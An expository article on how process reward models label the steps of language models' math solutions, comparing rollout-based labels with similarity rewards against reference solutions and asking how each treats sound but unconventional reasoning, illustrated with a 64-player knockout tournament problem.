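# Step labels from rollouts and their treatment of sound but unconventional reasoning

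## What does it mean to call a reasoning step good?

A language model usually writes out its working before it answers a mathematics problem. To train the model or choose between several of its solutions, researchers can check only the final answer or grade each step of the working. Grading the steps requires a label for each one, and researchers have not agreed on what that label should measure.

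A *step* is one unit of a written solution, such as a sentence, a line or a numbered stage. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convenience. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a step as typically a coherent move, such as a deduction or an intermediate conclusion, but notes that some training methods count the whole response as one step and others count every token (a word or fragment of a word). The *prefix* is the problem together with all the steps written so far. A grader has to read a step together with its prefix, since a sentence that is a fair deduction from one prefix can fail to follow from another. The *final answer* is the solution's conclusion, which in mathematics is often a number that a program can compare with the known answer.

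### A tournament with 64 players

Sixty-four players enter a knockout tournament. The loser of each game goes out, and no game ends in a draw. How many games does it take to find a winner?

Most people count the games round by round. The first round has 32 games, because 64 players make 32 pairs. The later rounds have 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 63 games. Suppose this is the reference solution, the worked answer that comes with the problem in a dataset.

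The unusual route counts eliminated players instead of rounds. Each game eliminates one player, and the tournament ends when one remains, so eliminating the other 63 takes 63 games. This argument is shorter than the usual one and just as correct. It also works directly for 100 players (99 games), where counting by rounds gets messy because the field no longer halves evenly. Its steps are still unconventional because the reference solution does not contain them. A step can also be unconventional relative to a model if that model rarely writes it.

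A solution might open with "The first round has 64 games". This step is wrong, but it sounds like the usual approach and differs from the reference solution's opening line by only one number.

A sensible grader would accept "The first round has 32 games" and "Each game removes one player", and would reject "The first round has 64 games". The difficulty also arises outside puzzles. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers who evaluate models, notes that most reasoning problems have many solution paths.

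### Rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps

Under *outcome supervision*, feedback depends only on the final result. Both correct routes through the tournament problem earn full credit, and the solution that starts from 64 games, which would probably go on to 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 127, earns none. Unusual routes are not penalized if they reach the right answer, but the feedback doesn't show which step led to a wrong answer, and it rewards any mistakes made on the way to a right one. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step instead. A model that learns from step labels to score the steps of new solutions is a *process reward model*; its counterpart that learns from final results is an outcome reward model.

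People supplied the early step labels. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. Training on final answers and training on human-written reasoning led to similar rates of wrong answers (23.5% and 22.3%), but among solutions with the right answer, faulty reasoning appeared in 19.8% under the outcome-based method and 11.4% under the process-based one. The raters often disagreed, so the size of that gap is uncertain. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) moved to the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Its process reward model was better than its outcome reward model at picking out correct solutions. Because human labelling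 on that scale is expensive, others turned to automatic methods, either sampling continuations from a step to see how many reach the known answer or comparing the step with the steps of a reference solution.

### Three properties that a label may track

These substitutes measure different things, and human labels often measure a mixture. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria in the literature into four groups, of which validity and utility matter most here. Validity concerns whether the step contains an error. Utility concerns whether the step contributes to reaching the correct answer, and the literature defines it in two ways. Some work counts a step as useful if it follows the ground-truth solution, while other work treats its utility as proportional to the probability of reaching the correct answer from there. The first definition requires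 a worked solution and the second requires only the correct answer, and a step can be useful under one but not the other. It seems better to treat them as separate properties, which makes three with validity.

A step is *sound* if its claim is true and follows from the prefix, regardless of which solver continues from it. A step is *useful to a particular solver* if that solver is likely to reach the correct answer after it, so the same step may be useful to one solver but not to another. A step *resembles the reference* if something close to it appears in the reference solution.

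A reasoning step can be sound without being useful. Given the hint "Each game removes one player", a weak solver that has only ever counted rounds may ignore it, or misapply it and conclude that a knockout tournament with 64 players needs 64 games. A stronger solver would finish in one line. Lightman and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem early in their data collection, when solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable, correct steps that made hardly any progress.

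A step can also be useful without being sound. In one of the word problems that Uesato and colleagues used, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote the nonsensical statement that there are "2 days in a day", which led it to multiply by two and get the correct answer, 12.

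Model solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts examined solutions that ended in the right answer and found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those on grade-school problems and 51.8% of those on the olympiad-level problems of the Omni-MATH dataset. The solutions came from 2024 models, and the sampling deliberately balanced strong and weak ones, so the percentages do not carry over to current systems. The rise with difficulty is more informative because it held for all the models that supplied solutions.

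A step's resemblance to a reference solution does not determine whether it is sound. "The first round has 64 games" is almost a copy of a reference step but is false, while "Each game removes one player" is true and has no counterpart in the reference. Lee and Hockenmaier use the example of a game in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. Their sample solution for 4, 5, 6 and 7 is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. The step 6 − 4 = 2 does not appear there, but it is part of another correct solution, because 5 + 7 = 12 and 12 × 2 = 24. A grader with one reference can only check whether a step belongs to that solution. With a list of every solution, it could check whether the step belongs to any of them, but making such a list is feasible for a game with four numbers and hopeless for most mathematics.

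Human labelling has never isolated soundness perfectly. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to look for the first "major mistake", which they defined to include false information but also any step the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution, and that second criterion concerns usefulness. Under the written instructions for PRM800K, a positive step had to make progress and be correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A correct calculation that a labeller could not easily check counted as negative, which puts unusual steps at a disadvantage when they make large leaps.

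The two projects also differed in what they showed annotators. Uesato and colleagues showed them the reference solution next to the model's, while Lightman and colleagues showed only the correct final answer, so as not to bias them towards one path. Concern about unconventional steps therefore dates back at least to PRM800K.

Automatic labels have not settled what makes a step good. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that labels from sampled continuations reflect how well the later steps go rather than whether the step itself is correct. The name "process reward model" obscures this difference. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some work uses the name for models that estimate the chance of eventual success, while they use it for models that judge whether each step is correct.

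### How researchers test a step grader

Much of the evidence on these labels comes from two tests, and they favour different properties.

In *best-of-N selection*, a language model writes N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores them, and the experimenter checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The result is the fraction of problems for which that answer is right. A process reward model scores each step, so the experimenter also needs a rule for combining the step scores into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Gadetsky and colleagues mostly used the score of the last step. Either way, the test checks only the final answer, so the face-mask solution would count as a success.

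ProcessBench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, concerns the steps themselves. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level, and for each one a model must find the earliest wrong step or declare that there is none. The task stops at the earliest error because the steps after it can be hard to judge. If a solution miscalculates x as 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. The solution that starts with 64 games has its first error in the opening step. The solution that counts removed players has no error, so a grader that objects to any of its steps gets the case wrong.

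The headline figure is an F1 score. Let *a* be the accuracy on flawed solutions, where a hit requires naming the exact step, and let *b* be the accuracy on error-free solutions, where a hit requires reporting no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. If a grader never reports an error, *b* is 100%, but *a* and the F1 score are both zero. A grader that reports errors too readily, with *a* at 90% and *b* at 30%, gets an F1 score of 45%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. Process reward models produce graded scores, but ProcessBench requires a verdict, so the experimenter must also set a cutoff. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, reports an error at the first step that scores below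 0.5.

The two tests agree only in part. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results on both for a range of graders and found a fairly strong relationship (an R² of 0.69), with exceptions, some of them large. Zheng and colleagues measured an average F1 score of 31.5 for Math-Shepherd, a reward model whose labels came from sampled continuations, and 56.5 for a model they trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Gadetsky and colleagues later used the same two models to pick the best of eight solutions, and both averaged 60.4% across three sets of problems. Every reward model in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect selector would have reached 69.1%. A grader can evidently be much worse than another at locating errors and no worse at choosing answers, at least with that one solution-writing model and only eight candidates.

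If a reward model scores the unusual route to the tournament problem far too low, neither test might reveal the bias. In best-of-N selection, the experimenter still records a right answer as long as another candidate counts the rounds correctly. ProcessBench would count the mistake, but only as one case among the error-free solutions, and its labels do not separate conventional solutions from unconventional ones. A grader that rejected every unusual route could still score well if such routes were rare in the collection.

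The experts who labeled ProcessBench may also have had biases. Even with doctoral-level training, they hesitated over the harder problems when they were unsure of the correct approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions but still told them to check the model's work step by step. The guidelines also count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. One expert might accept "Each game removes one player, so 63 games" while another finds it incomplete. Zheng and colleagues dropped a solution if no three experts, out of at most five, agreed on it. This removed roughly 30% of solutions, and some of these may well have contained odd but correct arguments.

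High scores on either test are therefore weak evidence that a grader treats unusual reasoning fairly. Examining how each kind of label is produced, and how it applies to a step like "Each game removes one player", is a better way to find out which labels penalize the unusual route and why.

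## How do similarity rewards score a step that departs from the reference?

A similarity reward scores a step by how closely it matches a step of a reference solution. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* for problems that a small model cannot yet solve. Outcome-based training fails on such problems because the model learns from the difference between its successful and failed attempts, so it has nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce expert solutions token by token, tends to overfit when the solutions are long and few. Deng and colleagues also start from expert solutions, but they have the model write one step at a time and reward it for matching the expert's step closely.

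### From an expert solution to a score

In Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the expert is another language model, DeepSeek R1, whose solutions come as numbered steps with short titles. Each step counts as one action. They cut a solution of N steps into N − 1 training examples. In example k, the prompt contains the problem and the expert's first k − 1 steps, and the model must write step k. For the tournament problem, the first prompt would contain only the question, and the target would be "The first round has 32 games". The second prompt would add that sentence, and the target would be the step about the second round's 16 games.

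The model responds in two parts. It first thinks freely, in a monologue of any length and style, and then writes the step. A program ignores the monologue and compares the step with the expert's. (A response in the wrong format gets −1 instead.) The score is

R = 2M / T

where T is the number of elements in the two texts together and M is the number of matched elements. To find M, the program looks for the longest unbroken run that the texts share, then searches in the same way to the left and right of that run. Identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0.

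The scores feed into GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes eight responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

### Scoring the tournament steps

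This example simplifies the actual text matching by treating whole words as the elements and ignoring capitals. The reference step, "The first round has 32 games", has six words. A paraphrase, "Round one has 32 games", has five, so T is 11. The longest shared run is "has 32 games", and "round" also matches to the left of it, so M is 4 and the score is 8/11, or 0.73.

"Each game removes one player" shares no words with the reference ("game" and "games" count as different words), so it scores 0. The false step "The first round has 64 games" matches five of six words and scores 10/12, or 0.83.

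| Step | Sound? | Score by words | Score by characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one has 32 games | Yes | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Each game removes one player | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| The first round has 64 games | No | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The last column is closer to practice because it uses SequenceMatcher, the standard Python tool that Deng and colleagues use to compare plain text character by character. The order of the scores stays the same. The unconventional step now gets 0.25, and a little over half of that comes from matching the letters of "game".

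If a group contained only these three responses, GRPO would use their word scores to give the paraphrase an advantage of +0.56, the unconventional step −1.40 and the false step +0.85. Training would then make the false step more likely and the sound unconventional step less likely. The example somewhat overstates the problem, since real steps are longer than six words and a model that starts from 64 games would go on to write more numbers that don't match the reference. But the formula doesn't measure truth, so a false step loses points only if its text differs from the reference.

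### What the method achieves

The method supplies a signal where outcome training has none, and the models improve. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 1,000 hard problems with R1's solutions, and tested it on four sets of competition-level mathematics. The untrained model averaged 24.6. Fine-tuning on the same solutions lowered the average to 16.6 or less, and outcome training alone left it at 24.5. The step-by-step similarity reward raised the average to 27.6, and outcome training afterwards brought it to 28.3. Comparing whole solutions instead of single steps gave an average of 25.9, so splitting the solutions into steps accounts for part of the gain.

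These margins are small. The seven scores printed for the similarity reward actually average 26.9, so one of them is probably a misprint. Two of the test sets have only 30 problems each, so one extra solved problem moves some of the scores by 3.3 points.

A rival method, which reached 26.6, starts the model near the end of an expert solution, gradually moves the starting point back towards the beginning, and rewards only the final answer. Like similarity rewards, it gives the model something to learn from on problems it can't solve from scratch, but any route from the starting point to the answer earns full credit. Another way to get a training signal from expert solutions is to train a critic to tell expert reasoning from the model's own.

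The gains were larger in software engineering, where the action is a command, such as a search through a program's files. Deng and colleagues extracted 134,000 training examples from 5,000 expert attempts to fix bugs. Training raised the share of bugs the model fixed from 5.8% to 14.8% when it was given the relevant files, compared with 8.4% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same starting point.

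### What softens the penalty and what hides it

The similarity reward does not score the monologue directly, so the model can reason there about eliminated players and then write "The first round has 32 games" without losing reward. But GRPO applies the same relative score to every token of a response, including the monologue. If a line of reasoning leads to the step "Each game removes one player", training makes both the reasoning and the step less likely.

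The expert's prefix limits the number of places where a departure lowers the reward. Once the prompt contains "The first round has 32 games", the natural next step is to go on to the second round, and even a model that tends to use the elimination argument is unlikely to switch to it. The penalty therefore falls on the first step, where the two routes diverge.

The prefix also prevents the model from building on its own steps. After the model writes "Each game removes one player", the next example starts from the expert's step instead. The model never finishes the elimination argument in training, so no score reflects the fact that the argument works. Deng and colleagues found that adding the title of the expert's next step to the prompt improved results further. A title like "Count the first-round games" would reveal the expert's route in advance, leaving few departures to penalize because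 the prompt had already ruled them out.

Outcome training afterwards gives every route to the right answer full credit again, which should undo some of the damage, but it can only reinforce what the model still writes. If the first phase has made the elimination argument so rare that it never appears in eight attempts, the second phase cannot reward it. Deng and colleagues measured accuracy and the length of solutions but not their variety, so the rise from 27.6 to 28.3 does not show whether unusual routes came back.

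GRPO compares responses within a group, so the penalty for a departure also depends on the other responses. If eight responses all took the same unusual route, they would get similar scores, and the training procedure discards groups whose scores hardly vary. The penalty is largest when only one response in the group departs from the reference.

### Comparing results or meanings instead of words

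Several other step rewards are designed to measure more than wording, with good reason. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tested rewarding a model's medical reasoning for word overlap with a reference, and found this less effective than rewards derived from paths in a graph of medical facts. A word-overlap reward encourages a model to mention the right terms but doesn't check that the connections between them are valid.

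One alternative is to compare the steps' numerical results. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a step on a grade-school word problem gets 1 if it matches a calculation in the reference solution and 0 otherwise. The false near-copy now gets 0, because 64 is not among the reference's results (32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 63). The elimination argument scores better than before, but partly by luck, because its "one player per game" could match the unrelated single game of the final round.

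Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, apply the same idea to problems with images and combine the matches with a check of the final answer. Let F be 1 if the format is right, C be 1 if the final answer is correct, P be the share of steps whose results match the reference in order, and K be 1 if the last step agrees with the answer that the model reports. The reward is

0.10F + 0.25C + 0.75CP(1 + 0.15K)

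Because C multiplies P, a solution with a wrong answer gets no credit for matching steps. A correct solution that matches at every step scores 1.21. A correct four-step solution that matches only on the final answer scores 0.57, and a well-formatted wrong solution scores 0.10. A correct but unusual solution therefore scores higher than any wrong one, which is a clear improvement on text matching.

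A correct but unusual solution still loses more than half the reward, and GRPO then amplifies the gap. If the other seven solutions in its group of eight match the reference fully, the unusual one gets a relative score of about −2.6, and training makes it less likely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative derivation may get incomplete credit. Their models improved by 4.0 points on average, but their procedure also included other kinds of training, and they did not test the step reward separately.

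Other methods measure how much of the reference a solution covers. *R1-VL* (2025) rewards solutions that contain key intermediate steps, with some tolerance for wording. In *DRT* (2026), a large language model counts the reference steps whose main inference or conclusion appears in the solution, and the reward depends on the fraction reproduced. The elimination argument would reproduce one of the seven reference steps, the one that gives the total of 63. *DRT* adds a bonus to allow exploration beyond the shortest path, because the model's solutions had become so similar that their rewards barely differed. But this bonus also depends on covering enough of the reference, so it seems better suited to a solution that adds steps than to one that replaces them.

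A third group uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) embeds every step and aligns the model's sequence with the reference by dynamic time warping, which can match sequences of different lengths. Embeddings handle paraphrases well, but "64 games" and "32 games" would probably also get nearly the same embedding.

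In *Audio-DeepThinker*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sounds. In the first stage, the reward for reasoning was the average of an embedding similarity and a language model's rating, which compared the whole reasoning with a reference. The second stage used harder questions and kept only the rating, because they argued that embedding similarity penalizes equally valid reasoning that looks different. The rating is more flexible, but one of its criteria is whether the model follows the same strategy as the reference, so an elimination argument could still lose points. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 73.1% to 74.0% after the second stage, but the training questions changed along with the reward, so the gain may not come from dropping the embeddings.

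Some methods use similarity rewards only for failed attempts. In *CARFT* (2025), a solution with a wrong answer gets a reward between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how closely its embedding matches the reference. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) credits a step in a failed attempt if it resembles a point in a reference attempt beyond any already credited. This seems a better use of similarity because it still provides a signal when every attempt fails and does not penalize an unusual solution that reaches the right answer. However, a good but unusual step in a failed attempt still earns nothing.

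### How often do correct alternatives lose credit?

Few studies have measured this directly. Deng and colleagues left the comparison of different similarity functions to future work, as Li and colleagues did with comparisons between valid references. Accuracy can rise after training even if the reward gives lower scores to many correct alternatives, as long as the conventional route usually works.

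*GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps and websites, shows why a matching score alone can't distinguish valid alternatives from mistakes. Suppose an agent takes the demonstrated action half the time. Its matching score is 50% whether it spends the other half on a different valid action, and so never makes a mistake, or on an invalid one, and so is wrong half the time. An agent can also raise its matching score without lowering its error rate by taking the demonstrated action instead of valid alternatives.

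The best available error rate comes from a different kind of grader. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) tested an evaluator that judged code submissions with and without a reference solution, using the verdicts of test scripts as the standard. With the reference, the evaluator wrongly rejected at most 0.3% of correct submissions, about the same as without it. It also approved fewer incorrect ones. On implementation tasks, the rate of wrong approvals was 14.3% without the reference, 1.6 times the rate with it. In one case, the reference helped the evaluator recognize that a different implementation did the same thing.

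The 0.3% comes from whole programs whose function could be tested, so it may not carry over to single steps of an argument. But the result suggests that a grader can consult a reference and still accept work that differs from it. The problem arises when a good step is defined as one that resembles the reference.

### Adding more references

If a single reference is too narrow, evaluators can write several and count the best match. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does this in STEPSTEM, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics that combine text with images. STEPSTEM is for evaluating finished models, not training them, but its score works much like the rewards above.

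The evaluation first compares every step of the model's solution with every step of a reference. It then pairs the steps using dynamic programming, which builds the best overall alignment from the best alignments of shorter stretches. The alignment may skip steps but must keep them in order, so if a model proves two facts in the opposite order from the reference, only one of them can match. To allow for such differences, a language model also judges how many of the reference's key points appear anywhere in the solution. The process score combines the two results, and when a problem has several references, the highest score counts.

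The same solution can receive substantially different scores under different valid references. One problem is to find the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. One reference computes the contribution of each mass directly, and the other uses the inertia tensor, which summarizes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4 with an image generator and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the right answer, but GPT-5.4 scored highest against the first reference (0.65) and Gemini against the second (0.70). With only one reference, one of these models would have lost points for using the other method.

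Taking the best match fixes this only where someone has written a second solution. For STEPSTEM, experts looked for alternatives themselves and asked strong models to propose others, keeping those that were correct and substantially different. This gave 72 of the 283 problems a second reference and 14 a third. Only one of the 30 mathematics problems has a second reference, though it is unlikely that the other 29 can all be solved in only one way.

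The best match can also depend more on the form of the references than on the quality of the reasoning. The references in STEPSTEM include drawings, which some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, cannot produce. Gemini tied for the highest accuracy on problems with written answers, but its process score averaged 42.9 out of 100 on the problems it got right, while GPT-5.4 with an image generator averaged 68.8 on the problems it got wrong. This is partly intended, because the benchmark is meant to test reasoning with images, but the score would be a badly misleading measure of soundness. Three experts checked the process scores on 20 problems and broadly agreed with them, but they were counting how many reference steps each solution covered in order, which also measures resemblance.

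Training methods also use several references. *LiteGUI* (2026) scores an agent's action against every valid action that annotators have listed and keeps the highest score. *ActionOPD* (2026) samples three responses from a stronger teacher model and compares actions by meaning. If the teacher chooses action A twice and action B once, A earns 1.25 and B earns 1, so the less common choice earns only slightly less. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) has the model propose several decision paths and rewards agreement with any of them, weighted by how well each covers the annotated path. This saves annotators work, but a proposal with no coverage of the annotated path earns nothing, so which alternatives count still depends on one written solution.

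If the tournament problem came with two references, one that counts rounds and one that counts eliminated players, "Each game removes one player" would now score 1. "The first round has 64 games" would still score 0.83, because an extra reference can raise a step's best match but never lower it. A third solver might begin with "Consider both halves separately", which shares no word with either reference and scores 0. Yet the route is sound, since each half of the draw has 32 players and needs 31 games, and the final brings the total to 31 + 31 + 1 = 63. Adding references makes more routes count as conventional, but it doesn't help a sound route that nobody wrote down. Labels from rollouts require only the final answer, so they don't depend on a written route.

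## How do rollouts turn a final answer into step labels?

To grade a step, a program gives a language model, called the *completer*, the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The completer samples several continuations, called *rollouts*, each ending in a final answer, and the program compares these answers with the known one. The step gets a higher grade when more rollouts reach the known answer.

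*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure to label steps without human annotators. The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by how games that continue from it turn out. *Math-Shepherd* likewise defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

### Hard and soft labels

The program cuts a solution after a step and samples N rollouts from that point. Let a₁, …, a_N be their final answers and a\* the correct answer. Wang and colleagues define two labels:

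hard label = 1 if a_j = a\* for at least one j, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of rollouts with a_j = a\*) / N

The soft label estimates the *step value*, the probability that this completer reaches the correct answer from the prefix ending in that step. The hard label records only whether any of the completer's rollouts reached the correct answer.

For the tournament problem, suppose the program samples eight rollouts after each of three possible opening steps. The counts below are invented.

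| Step | Sound? | Successful rollouts (invented) | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first round has 32 games | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Each game removes one player | Yes | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The first round has 64 games | No | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0.375 |

Text matching ranked the false step first and the unconventional one last. The soft labels rank the unconventional step above the false one, but still below the usual one. The hard labels mark both sound steps as correct, but they also mark the false step as correct because the completer fixed the mistake in three rollouts.

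A stricter cutoff would reject the false step. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) divide the value after a step by the value at the start, when the completer has only the problem, and accept the step if the ratio exceeds 0.5. They weight the rollouts by how probable the completer finds their text, but the example here uses plain counts. If the completer solved the tournament problem in all eight attempts from scratch, the unconventional step would pass with 0.75 and the false step would fail with 0.375. However, a sound step that cut the success rate to 3 of 8 would also fail. When they compared their ratio with human labels on 1,000 steps, Sun, Du and colleagues noted that some correct steps may lower it slightly because the reasoning is unconventional.

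Stricter cutoffs have not always helped. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-positives" for steps that get a positive label from very few successful rollouts. It notes that raising the cutoff does not simply remove the problem and can make the trained reward model worse.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer, a small open mathematics model called LLemma-7B, wrote eight rollouts per step. They trained their process reward model on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, since a language model can learn a yes-or-no label by predicting one of two special tokens.

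The results were strong for 2023. Choosing among 256 DeepSeek-67B solutions per problem, the reward model picked a correct one for 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of a 500-problem sample from MATH. An outcome reward model reached 92.6% and 45.3%, and a majority vote over the answers reached 88.2% and 45.4%. Using the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Outcome rewards raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%.

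On MATH, a verifier trained on the automatic labels also selected solutions better than one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. This does not show that the automatic labels were more accurate, because Wang and colleagues had about four times as much data and their solutions resembled the ones being tested, whereas GPT-4 wrote those in PRM800K.

They checked the labels themselves on a much smaller scale, by grading 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four rollouts per step from LLaMA2-70B, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. They also compared rollouts with two ways of matching steps to a reference solution. A rule that accepts a step if its number matches that of a reference step was right for 75.0% of steps. A language model can match more flexibly, by accepting a step that implies or is implied by a reference step. A version of this approach reached 75.6% with LLaMA2-13B,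 while rollouts from a completer of the same size reached 85.0%.

That is direct evidence in favour of rollouts, but the difference amounts to about 15 steps, all from easy problems. Wang and colleagues didn't report how many of the steps matching mislabelled were sound alternatives, so such steps may account for much of the gap or very little of it.

### How much can eight rollouts show?

Each rollout either succeeds or fails, so the count of successes follows a binomial distribution, as for a biased coin. If the step value is p, all N rollouts fail with probability

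(1 − p)^N

and the step then gets a hard label of 0 even though the completer can reach the answer from it. For a step with a value of 0.75, this almost never happens. It matters for steps that the completer finds difficult to continue.

| Step value | All fail, N = 8 | All fail, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 19% |

The risk also grows with the number of steps. If ten sound steps each have a value of 0.3, there is about a 45% chance that at least one gets a hard label of 0. The real risk would tend to be lower, because values usually rise as a sound solution nears its answer. But a single low score can matter a great deal, because Wang and colleagues judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step.

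More rollouts reduce these errors but make false steps more likely to get a hard label of 1. If the completer recovers from a false step only 5% of the time, the step gets that label in 34% of cases with eight rollouts and in 81% with 32. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that their hard labels became less accurate when they increased N beyond four, and they suspected false positives. Their soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels.

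Soft labels have no such built-in drift. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, show that the soft label is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated sampling equals the step value, and that no other unbiased estimate from the same rollouts has a lower variance. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

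√(p(1 − p) / N)

With eight rollouts, the standard error of a step's estimated value is 0.18 if the true value is 0.5, 0.15 if it is 0.75 and 0.11 if it is 0.1. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

Errors of this size make the tournament labels less informative than they look. If both sound steps had a true value of 0.875, all eight rollouts from the usual step would succeed about a third of the time, and six or fewer from the unconventional step would succeed about a quarter of the time. A gap between 1 and 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that the completer handles the unusual route worse. Even the gap between 0.75 and 0.375 is about 1.6 standard errors.

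Evidence is mixed on whether hard or soft labels train a better model. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly on a small test set, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Soft labels at least distinguish a step with one successful rollout from a step with eight.

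Another option is to keep the count and treat it as a noisy observation. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of plausible values for each step instead of a single number. If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, the model does well when its predicted range makes that count likely, so it need not predict exactly 0.75. When selecting among 16 solutions to problems with images, this raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average compared with training on the plain fraction. But the selection rule also deducts points for uncertain steps, which could count against unusual solutions if the model's predictions are least certain for steps that were rare in training.

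### Reducing the number of rollouts

A ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts if the completer writes eight after every step. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *From Static to Dynamic* that Math-Shepherd solutions average six to seven steps, which implies more than 20 million rollouts for the 440,000 solutions. Researchers have tried to reduce this computation by checking fewer steps, sampling less at each step, or getting more information from the same rollouts.

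Luo and colleagues check fewer steps. Their method, OmegaPRM, relies on an earlier finding that a reward model can learn enough from the steps up to the first error. To find that error in a solution, it runs a binary search:

1. Sample rollouts from the midpoint of the solution.
2. If any rollout succeeds, treat the first half as correct and search the second half.
3. If none succeeds, search the first half.
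4. Repeat until the remaining stretch is short enough to count as one step.

With k rollouts per check, the number of rollouts for an M-step solution grows with k log M instead of kM. At Luo and colleagues' setting of k = 8, a 16-step solution takes about four checks instead of 16, or 32 rollouts instead of 128.

OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and reuses them as new solutions to search. It favours rollouts that start from a prefix with a high success rate but end in a wrong answer, because these probably contain an avoidable mistake. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labelled examples, 75 times the 200,000 collected by checking every step. Binary search only reduces 16 checks to four, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

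Sun, Du and colleagues compared two ways of searching for the first error in 800 flawed solutions. Checking steps in order until the first error took 4,204 checks, while binary search took 2,620, or 38% fewer. The difference was limited because the solutions averaged only ten steps and the in-order search could often stop early. Their own version of binary search starts at an earlier step for hard problems, where first errors tend to come sooner, and at a later step for easy ones, but this only reduced the number of checks to 2,539. They saved more by varying the number of rollouts with the problem's difficulty, between 16 and 72 instead of a fixed 48. With both changes, their method generated 64% less text than the in-order search.

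Ma and colleagues adjust the number of rollouts for each step. Their procedure starts with six rollouts, sorts them into three groups by length and by the model's confidence, and adds rollouts to the most uncertain group until the estimates settle or the total reaches 32. Steps with a value between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and steps below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. This allocation suits soft labels, whose standard error is largest for values near 0.5. It would suit hard labels poorly, because a sound step that the completer rarely manages to continue would get few rollouts when it needs many. With seven rollouts, a step with a value of 0.1 would be labeled 0 nearly half the time.

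*SAPO* (2026) uses a trained verifier to estimate where the first error is, then runs rollouts at that point. If the verifier marks an unusual step as wrong, the rollouts can correct that label. But if it wrongly accepts a step, the procedure may never check that step.

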